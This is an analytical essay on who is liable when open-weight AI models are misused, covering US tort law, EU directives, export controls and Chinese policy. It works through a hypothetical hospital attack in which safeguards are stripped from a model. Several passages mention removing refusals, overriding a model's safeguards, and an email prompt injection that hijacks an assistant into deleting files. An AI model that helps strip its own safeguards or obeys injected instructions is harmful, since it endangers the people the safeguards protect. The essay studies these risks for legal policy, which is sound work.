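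Courts have rarely extended market-share liability beyond the drug DES. It worked there because every company used the same formula, so market share was a reasonable measure of the danger each had created. AI models differ in how useful they are for hacking and how easily people can strip their safeguards. Suppose attackers use developer G's model in half of all attacks on hospitals, although it accounts for only 10% of downloads. If damages totaled $10 million, G would pay $1 million, though its share of the danger is closer to $5 million. It is also unclear how to measure the market, since a model can have many downloads but account for little of the world's AI use.

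In *Hamilton*, New York's court also refused to apply market-share liability to handguns. The guns were not identical, victims could often identify the maker, and the companies had marketed their guns in different ways. The hospital would face similar objections. It would have a better chance if D had used one of several nearly identical copies of a single model, but all the copies would come from the same base developer anyway.

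### Do B and D's actions let A off?

The proximate cause requirement rules out liability for harms too remote from the careless act. A would argue that B's retraining and D's crime were superseding causes, meaning later acts that relieve A of responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. A would have difficulty showing that, because AI companies have warned publicly about hacking for years and people have stripped the safeguards from thousands of open models. The RAND primer notes that A's argument might be stronger if the attack was of a kind nobody had seen before.

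Whether A is liable also depends on why publishing the model was careless. If it was careless because someone might remove the safeguards and attack a hospital, it would make little sense to excuse A because someone did. An older edition of the Restatement, which Ramakrishnan cites, makes the same point about crimes in general. But if A was careless only because its model gave bad medical advice, the claim fails, because the attack has nothing to do with what A did wrong.

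How B altered the model also matters. Choi thinks A has a stronger defence when someone retrains a model and substantially changes its behaviour. If B only removed the refusals, D used skills that A had put there, but if B spent months training the model on stolen hacking tools, D may have relied mainly on skills that B had added. The hospital could test this by removing the refusals from A's original and comparing it with the altered copy. If both could carry out the attack, B's extra training made little difference.

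A could also try to blame the model, by arguing that nobody could have predicted its behaviour. Choi finds this much less persuasive. A developer that releases something volatile without proper controls is still responsible for the general kind of harm it should have expected, even if it couldn't predict the details.

B and C may also be liable. Choi says negligence law would hold unpaid hobbyists to the same standard as paid experts, so B couldn't use inexperience as a defense. C's liability depends on what it knew and could control, and on whether a federal immunity for websites covers it. The case against C would be stronger if it ran the model for D on its own machines and ignored obvious signs of an attack than if it only listed a file.

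Suppose a jury awards $10 million in damages and assigns 60% of the fault to D, 20% to B, 10% to C and 10% to A. In a state where each party pays only its own share, A owes $1 million. In a state where a victim can collect the whole amount from any liable party, A might have to pay all $10 million and then try to recover the other $9 million from people who have disappeared or have no money.

### Carelessness is different from helping

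The hospital might also accuse A of aiding and abetting D. Two recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that this claim would fail. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies had helped the group by letting it use their platforms and by recommending its content. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, because they had offered the group the same service as everyone else and the family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

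In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun companies of helping drug cartels by supplying dealers they knew sold guns illegally. Mexico had to allege this kind of violation because a federal statute otherwise protects gun companies from such suits. The Court again ruled unanimously against the claim, because Mexico had plausibly alleged at most that the companies knew of some illegal sales and did too little about them.

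A published its weights for everyone, gave D no special help and probably didn't know that D existed. That looks more like *Taamneh* than like knowingly helping a burglar. The answer would change if A's staff had helped a known criminal group remove the model's safeguards.

Neither decision rules out a negligence claim. The Court was deciding what counts as helping a wrongdoer, not how much care a company owes the people harmed, and a person can carelessly make a crime possible without wanting it to happen. State courts also have the last word on their own negligence law. But A's lawyers would certainly cite both cases, because they reflect a general reluctance to hold a company liable for crimes that some of its many users commit.

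### Should liability follow control?

Some people in the AI industry think developers of base models should never be liable for what others do with them. Ramakrishnan cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that liability should attach to specific applications built for customers, not to the models they are built on. Those who build and run an application know what it is for and can monitor it, whereas A lost all control over the copy once B downloaded it. If A were liable for every use of its model, it might stop publishing, which would hurt harmless users.

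Logue (2026) gives a more careful version of this idea in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. To decide when companies should pay for harm without proof of carelessness, he asks who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure against it. The hospital itself may be part of the answer, since it can keep backups and buy insurance against attacks. C can also reduce the risk if it runs the model for D, but A can do very little once it has released the model.

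But before publication, A controlled the training data, the testing and the decision to release the weights. Losing control later was a foreseeable result of that decision, so it can't excuse it. If liability follows control at each stage, A should be liable for carelessness before the release, B for what it changed and C for what it hosted. This is close to how negligence law already works. Ng's rule would protect A even if A knew the model was extremely dangerous when it published it, which Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

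Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) reject the assumption that a model is either open or closed. By their reasoning, a court in the hospital example should look at what A released and what it kept. A developer that first gave the weights to a few approved researchers had a chance to discover problems, and a jury could reasonably expect it to have used that chance.

At the other extreme, Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants frontier developers to face strict liability. They would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, as people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger do. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…* mentions a similar recommendation from the Legal Priorities Project that specifically covered malicious use of open-sourced weights.

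Under strict liability, the hospital wouldn't have to argue over whether A should have published the model, but it would still have to prove that the model caused the loss. A could raise the same arguments about D's alternatives and about whose model it was. Courts may also resist comparing the release of a model to keeping a tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually don't impose strict liability for a dangerous object after it has left the defendant's possession. Once A publishes the weights, other people have copies that A doesn't control.

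Ramakrishnan's main objection is that the developer would pay for all the harm its release caused but receive only some of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students learns to rob a digital wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though it had only built a good teacher. Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still save money by making its model refuse any request that a criminal might also make.

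His objection is strong for ordinary programming help, but weaker for a model that can attack a hospital by itself. The more dangerous a skill is and the fewer honest uses it has, the less society loses if developers are reluctant to release it. But a hospital attacked with such a skill could probably also prove negligence, so strict liability would add less than it first appears. It would make the most difference when A had taken every reasonable precaution and the attack still happened.

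### When the harm comes from a rival's model

Now suppose A's release helps a competitor, R, catch up, or takes so many of R's customers that R cuts its testing to launch sooner. Nobody misuses A's model, but R's own model then damages the hospital. The hospital can sue R, but a claim against A would probably fail before it reached a jury.

It would be very hard to show that A owed the hospital a duty of care. Every successful product puts pressure on competitors, and some of them respond badly. If A had to protect the public from R's reaction to a free model, it would presumably also have to protect the public from R's reaction to a price cut or a better closed model. Courts have good reason to avoid a rule that makes companies liable for the mistakes their rivals make in response to ordinary competition.

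The hospital would also struggle to prove but-for cause. R might have caught up without A's release, for example by distilling a closed model or building on someone else's weights. Even if A's release had saved R nine months, the hospital would have to show what R would have launched without it, and whether the same attack would have happened later. To show that A caused R to test less, the hospital would need to know what testing R had planned before the release and why R changed those plans. A lawsuit against R might at least uncover records of this, because American courts can order companies to hand over relevant documents.

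Suppose those documents include a message in which R's chief executive wrote, "A's free model is killing us, so skip the last three weeks of tests." The message would be excellent evidence against R and would help to show that A's release was a but-for cause, but the claim against A would still fail on proximate cause. R knew about the tests and could have run them, but decided not to. If A was careless to publish its weights, that was because someone might misuse them, not because R might neglect its own model.

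The hospital would have a better case against A if R had built its product on A's weights and a hidden flaw in them had caused the damage, because the harm would then come from something A had made. R's failure to find the flaw might reduce A's share of the blame but would not necessarily remove it.

Courts have sometimes held one racer liable for another's crash. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenagers raced on a public road in Delaware, and one of them hit another car. The other racer never touched that car, but the state's supreme court upheld a verdict against both because racing on a public road was itself careless. Competing to build better models is different, because it is lawful and usually good for customers. But if A and R had agreed to skip a safety test so that neither would fall behind, the hospital could make a similar argument against both.

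## How product liability and new statutes divide the loss

In a product-liability case, the court judges the product rather than the developer's behavior. The victim has to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm but, unlike in a negligence case, usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Under California's jury instructions, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff in one common type of claim over a product's design has to prove that the defendant made or distributed the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting that burden to the defendant can help a victim considerably.

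The difference from negligence is smaller in practice, because weighing a product's risks against its benefits is much like deciding whether its developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also thinks the focus on design could confuse jurors in AI cases, since developers find a model's weights through training rather than designing them. If a developer skipped a test that would have revealed a dangerous behavior, the obvious complaint is that it skipped the test, and asking the jury about an alternative design would be odd.

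### Weights as products, and gifts as sales

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The trial court in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as one, and in 2025 a Missouri appeals court did the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app. But in 2023 a California state court refused to treat social media platforms as products. All three cases concerned services that a company ran for its users. A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, so a court could accept that a chatbot is a product and still doubt that the file is one.

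Product liability is also limited to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The Restatement includes companies that give a product away to promote another commercial activity. Ramakrishnan says this arguably covers a company that publishes weights to increase demand for something else it sells, as chipmakers and cloud companies do. He says a free release with no commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, though the developer can still be liable for negligence.

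Courts could drop the requirement of a commercial motive. But Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who built a free online application on a defective model would then be liable for the original developer's mistake, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects.

### What the European Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and each member state has to write it into national law. Article 4 counts software as a product. The directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, extend this to AI systems, whether people download them or use them online.

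It is less clear whether weights are software. The recitals exclude information, including the contents of e-books and "the mere source code of software". A 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, called source code "pure information". A developer could argue that weights are also just information because they are a list of numbers. But people download weights to run them, and the numbers determine what the model does. The Directive treats design files for 3D printers as products because they control a machine. A developer might reply that those files needed a special rule and weights didn't get one. A court would probably still treat a ready-to-run model as software because, under the recitals, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

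The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the new Directive nor the old one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, so the old rules apply to it if courts count from the first upload rather than from each download. The same is true of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so the Directive could cover a modified version of any of these models that a company starts selling now.

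Only people can claim under the Directive, and only for certain losses. In the hospital attack, it would separate the victims as follows.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury, and wages lost because of it | Yes |
| Family photos that the attack erased from a patient's laptop | Yes |
| The hospital's equipment | No |
| The hospital's medical records | No |
| The hospital's lost income | No |

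An insurer that has compensated a patient can take over the patient's claim. The hospital would have to sue under national law and would usually have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, with rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the hospital's chances depend on the country where it sues.

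### When a free release is commercial

The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity".

The recitals describe free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't meet this description, because it requires large hosting businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. A model under an ordinary open-source licence is more likely to qualify, but a court would still have to decide whether publishing weights without the training code counts as sharing the source code.

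The second part of the exemption, which requires the software to be supplied outside a commercial activity, is harder for companies to meet. Under Article 4, a supply can be commercial even if it is free. Under the recitals, uploading software to an open repository doesn't put it on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity, which leaves open when an upload is commercial. The recitals also discuss products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign, which the Directive covers because they have a business purpose. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service is doing something similar. A company would have a stronger case for the exemption if it published a small research model that it never expected to earn anything from. Universities and other non-profits will usually be exempt.

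Exempt weights can still end up in a commercial product. The company that sells the product, rather than the publisher of the weights, is then liable for defects in them. The victim can sue that company, but it may be a startup with little money.

### Components and altered copies

If the developer released the weights commercially, it can be liable too. Suppose a company sells a health app built on developer A's weights, and a defect in the weights makes the app recommend a dangerous dose of insulin. The patient can claim the full loss from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover some of it from the other. A isn't liable if the defect was in the app's design instead.

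Someone who alters a model also becomes its manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it commercially. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the copy for free would normally not qualify, so in the hospital attack the patient would have no product-liability claim against B.

Whether a business that alters a model counts as its manufacturer depends largely on what "substantial" means. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases the danger or creates a new one, and also alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version with the refusals deliberately removed. A company that later removed them and sold the result could argue that it was not the manufacturer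 because OpenAI had foreseen the change. Under a broader test in the recitals, any change to a product's risk profile is substantial, but an article normally prevails over a recital. A developer that tests carefully for misuse may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to the people who alter its model.

A can still defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the model. This defense should work if a fine-tuner trained the model on false medical advice. It works less well if the complaint is that A's safeguards were too easy to remove, because that defect would have existed at release.

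A loses this defence if a substantial modification happened within its control, which the Directive defines to include authorising or consenting to someone else's modification. Open licences authorise modification, so a literal reading could make A liable for defects in altered copies it has never seen. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to others connecting components to its product merely by leaving this technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But an open licence goes further by giving express permission. A court might still reject the literal reading because A has no practical control over the copies. Until one does, developers have a reason to write licences that forbid removing safeguards, even if they can't enforce the ban against anonymous users.

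The ability to supply updates also counts as control. A developer that could publish a necessary security fix but doesn't may therefore be liable for the resulting harm. It isn't liable merely because users failed to install a fix it published.

### When misuse reveals a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its foreseeable use. The recitals treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as that of children or an inattentive machine operator. Their discussion of obvious malfunctions describes foreseeable use as "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A cyberattack may be predictable, but it isn't lawful. A would argue that its model worked properly when it helped D attack the hospital, just as a sharp knife works properly for a murderer. An injured patient could answer that the public is entitled to expect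 companies not to publish models that can shut down hospitals. The patient's argument is reasonable, but the Directive fits malfunctions better than crimes, and much of the worry about open weights concerns crime.

Article 13 of the Directive prevents courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability for a defective product because a third party also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of an attacker exploiting a security weakness. Suppose A's model is defective, and an attacker hides instructions in an email to hijack an assistant built on it, which then deletes a customer's family photos. A couldn't shift the blame to the attacker, as it might in an American negligence case. It would owe the customer the full loss, unless the customer had contributed to it, for instance by carelessly ignoring a security update.

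The customer still has to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Evidence that rival models resist hijacking better would help but wouldn't be enough, because a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

### Easier proof

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The developer may have to compile its records into new documents, but courts must limit requests to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Courts must also presume some facts unless the developer disproves them.

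| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The developer fails to disclose the required evidence |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Defect | The product obviously malfunctions in normal use |
| Causation | The claimant has proved the defect, and it typically causes this kind of harm |
| Defect, causation or both | Full proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely |

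The last presumption matters most for AI. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. But none of the presumptions identifies which model an attacker used, and disclosure won't either, since A has no logs from downloaded copies.

A developer can also escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but not merely because the developer itself was unaware of it. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for risks, because under this rule a developer gains nothing by avoiding a test that others know how to run. However, the developer may still worry that a claimant will obtain the test results.

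### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Northern Ireland has to adopt the rules too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

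If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't sue a private party under the Directive until the country passes its own law. Meanwhile, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they could.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland plans to keep its rule that manufacturers are liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany keeps a defence for such defects in most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases. The Directive doesn't expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

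### American bills and California's new law

The United States has no comparable national law. Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would move American law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. A business that substantially modified a system before using it could be liable as its developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them but not to collect damages.

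Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model, and the protection would not cover recklessness. The act would not help A in the hospital case, because D was not a professional serving a client. A law that protected developers from liability for other people's crimes, like the 2005 statute that protects gun companies, would help A much more.

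According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of California's SB 813 would have let approved private organisations certify AI systems, giving developers a defence against certain lawsuits. By the summer of 2026, the bill focused on setting standards for auditors. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, lists no such defence among the bill's provisions. Under that draft, nobody would be liable "solely" for failing to meet one of the new standards.

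GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the governor approved the final version of the bill on 9 September. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems, starting on 1 January. Like A's own tests, these assessments could help either side in court, but an assessment of A's original weights provides little evidence about a copy that someone else has retrained.

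### Losses that nobody pays

Winning a case is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Suppose a small company with only $1 million fine-tunes a model that could cause a $10 million loss. It could spend $60,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of the loss from 10% to 5%. This would reduce the expected loss by $500,000, so the precaution is clearly worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than its $1 million, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by less than the $60,000 it costs.

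| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Company's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Under strict liability, the company would skip the precaution because it would save less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, the precaution would be worth its cost because a careful company owes nothing. This is one reason Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability can give worse incentives to companies that might become insolvent. But if the loss happens despite the precaution, the victim gets nothing under negligence, while strict liability would still pay $1 million.

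Foreign developers are another problem. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the Directive lets victims claim from its importer or authorised representative, or failing that from certain companies that store and ship its goods. This system suits physical goods better than model weights, because someone in Paris who downloads a model directly from a Chinese developer may not have dealt with any importer, and no company packed or shipped anything. If a European company built the model into its own product, the victim can sue that company. Otherwise, there may be nobody in Europe from whom the victim can claim compensation.

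Open licences usually state that the developer provides the software as is and accepts no liability. Under Article 15 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, neither such a term nor a cap in national law can limit what an injured person may claim. Warnings don't make a defective product safe. A licence can still determine which business bears the cost, for example by requiring a host to reimburse the developer, but the developer can recover only what the host is able to pay.

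Claims also expire, usually ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. People can keep using downloaded weights for longer than that, but a substantial modification starts a new period for the altered version.

### Insurance and liability for hosts

Compulsory insurance would help with insolvency. If the small company had to insure the full $10 million, a premium that matched the risk would be about $1 million without the precaution and $500,000 with it. The company would then have a strong reason to spend the $60,000, and the victim would receive full compensation.

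Even the lower premium would take half of the company's assets. A developer with billions of dollars could easily pay it, or cover the loss itself. Compulsory insurance could therefore leave the market to the largest companies, the outcome that supporters of open weights most want to avoid. Open models would also be unusually hard to insure, because neither the developer nor the insurer can see how many people use them or what for. Insurers might charge more for that uncertainty, or refuse to cover open models at all.

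Governments could instead make hosts liable, since hosts are easier to find than anonymous fine-tuners and often have more money. The Directive partly does this. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied the product to it. A distributor that can't do so within a month is liable itself. A host that got its weights directly from a Chinese developer with no European representative might have nobody to name. But a website that only lists other people's files could argue that it is an intermediary, not a distributor, and EU law gives intermediaries some protection.

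American courts have also extended product liability along the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan cites a 2021 California decision, *Loomis v. Amazon*, that gives three reasons for doing so: a distributor may be able to press the manufacturer to make the product safe, it may be the only company the victim can reach, and it can spread the cost. These reasons apply well to a cloud company that sells access to a model, but poorly to a hobbyist with a free application, who has no influence over the developer and no customers to share the cost.

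Liability for hosts could favour large firms too. A cautious host might list models only from developers that can afford insurance or promise to reimburse the host. A host that also develops models, as Amazon does, would have a commercial reason to be strict with small competitors.

The Directive gives small software companies limited help. A manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from them, but victims can still sue those companies directly. Exempting small developers altogether would protect them better but leave anyone injured by their models worse off.

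Member states may also set up compensation funds for victims who can't collect from anyone, preferably without using public money. A revenue-based levy would cost a small developer far less than a $500,000 premium. But if careful and careless companies of the same size paid the same levy, it would give neither a reason to spend $60,000 on a precaution.

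## What governments now require of those who publish weights

Courts decide who pays only after someone is harmed, and by then the weights may be on thousands of computers. Governments can also set conditions for release. By December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for developers of open-weight models. China required registration for some releases and had proposed stricter controls. The United States relied on voluntary testing that did not cover open-weight models.

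One release can fall under several sets of rules. EU law covers any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, and Chinese export law covers technology that leaves China. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, posts weights on a website that Europeans use, it has to consider both.

### Lighter duties for open models in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of them, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of serious harm on a large scale.

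| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
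| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

To get this relief, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict large users or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement with Moonshot, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. The smaller Qwen3.8 model that Alibaba released on ordinary open-source terms is much more likely to qualify.

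The EU's product-liability rules give developers a reason to forbid users from removing safeguards. But such a ban restricts how people may change the model, so a developer that adds one could lose the Act's lighter duties unless the Commission accepts the ban as a reasonable safety term.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 used a little over half the threshold amount. The largest Chinese training runs now use about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The strongest Chinese open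 models may therefore already have lost the relief or be close to losing it.

Above the threshold, the Act imposes the same duties on open and closed developers, but these are harder for open developers to carry out after release. They must track and report serious incidents, yet they will mostly rely on victims or the press to learn of those involving downloaded copies. The Act doesn't forbid publication outright. But if a developer's tests revealed a grave danger and its only safeguard was training the model to refuse, which users could easily undo, it would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk.

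When a developer must comply with the EU AI Act depends on when it released its model. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the rules took effect, so it had to comply from the start. Developers of models already on the market, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can try to stay outside the Act by clearly excluding Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties.

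### When a fine-tuner takes on the developer's duties

Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model also becomes a provider, the Act's word for the developer with legal duties, if the alteration used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If they can't find out how much computing power the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

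Almost nobody who strips a model of its safeguards will reach that level. Testers spent $4,400 doing this to Z.ai's newest model, which must be a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The hobbyist B from the hospital example would therefore have no obligations under this part of the Act, even though B's change may have made the model far more dangerous. Computing power is easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm an alteration can do.

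According to The Decoder, Cursor's own work accounted for 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5. That is far more than a third of what Moonshot used for K2.5, which would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate. If the remaining 15% corresponds to that estimate, the total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Because its share exceeds a third of Moonshot's, Cursor would be a provider if it sold Composer 2.5 in Europe, and it couldn't claim the relief for open source because it keeps the model closed. Its duties would cover only what it changed, such as the data it added, because the Act doesn't expect a fine-tuner to document someone else's training.

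### American export controls and published weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American rule on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but not to publish weights. Models whose weights were already public were exempt (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations used in training, ten times the European threshold. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and has not replaced it.

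Under the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone. The reason was that a licence can't keep a file from someone who can already download it. But the exemption would also have given a developer that disliked the licensing system another reason to publish.

The Commerce Department returned to export controls on 12 June 2026, when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had seen reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use the model to create hacking threats. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from the others, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a limited group of vetted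 users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued the US government over the loss of access.

Such an order would have the same effect on an American open-weight model only if it arrived before the upload. HSF Kramer notes that the department increasingly sends letters informing a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. A letter like that could in theory hold up a planned release, because a developer can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file, though the courts might not allow it.

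### Voluntary tests that leave out open models

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary tests for frontier models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a release, so it can assess the model's hacking ability. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The executive order says nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing AI models.

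Officials had until 1 August to work out the framework's details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They presented the result to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House still had not published the framework after settling the final version. Most of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

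The framework reportedly covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* led with the exemption for Chinese models, while Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) led with the one for American open models. The two reports are consistent if the framework exempts all open-weight models. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both kinds of model, so he lost on both points.

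On 12 August, Wired reported that White House officials planned to extend pre-release checks to open models once they matched the strongest closed ones, such as GPT-5.6. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), which relays that report, says that Wired expected the change within months but that the White House had published neither a threshold nor a list of models.

Leaving out open models seems backwards if the aim is to find dangers while someone can still act on them. Once weights are public, government testers can download and study them without anyone's permission, but so can attackers. A voluntary programme would also do little about Chinese releases unless Chinese developers chose to hand over their models early. American and British testers examined K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights, so early testing of a Chinese model is possible, though it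 still leaves the decision to publish with Moonshot.

The tests may be less voluntary for American companies than they sound. HSF Kramer argues that developers now have to weigh the risk of a sudden export order if they don't take part, although Anthropic gave the government an early look at its model and still received an order. An American developer of open weights faces the same uncertainty and has no testing process to go through.

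### What Washington has considered since

After Moonshot announced K3, some American officials wanted to go further, and by late July they were discussing bans on open models from particular countries and labels showing a model's origin, as Cheung and Wang report. People across the technology industry objected, including Nvidia's chief executive, according to the Straits Times. The government has put more effort into restricting Chinese developers' access to the chips they need for training. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

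These measures could slow the next Chinese model, whether open or closed, but they do nothing about misuse of weights already in circulation.

The bill to watch in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would let states keep stricter AI laws, widen the reporting of safety incidents, and require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of these changes is specific to open weights, but wider incident reporting would be as hard for open developers as it is in Europe.

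Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked the new majority to let the government halt the deployment of AI models that could cause a catastrophe. Congress would have to decide whether "deployment" includes posting weights. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has instead urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026). States may act sooner than Congress, since Democrats won six more governorships.

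In December 2026, American developers did not need a federal license to publish their models' weights. They also had no general federal duty to monitor a model after release, though they could still be sued.

### Why China has allowed open releases

China's government lets companies publish the weights of their best models partly because the country is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as America. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model once its weights are public.

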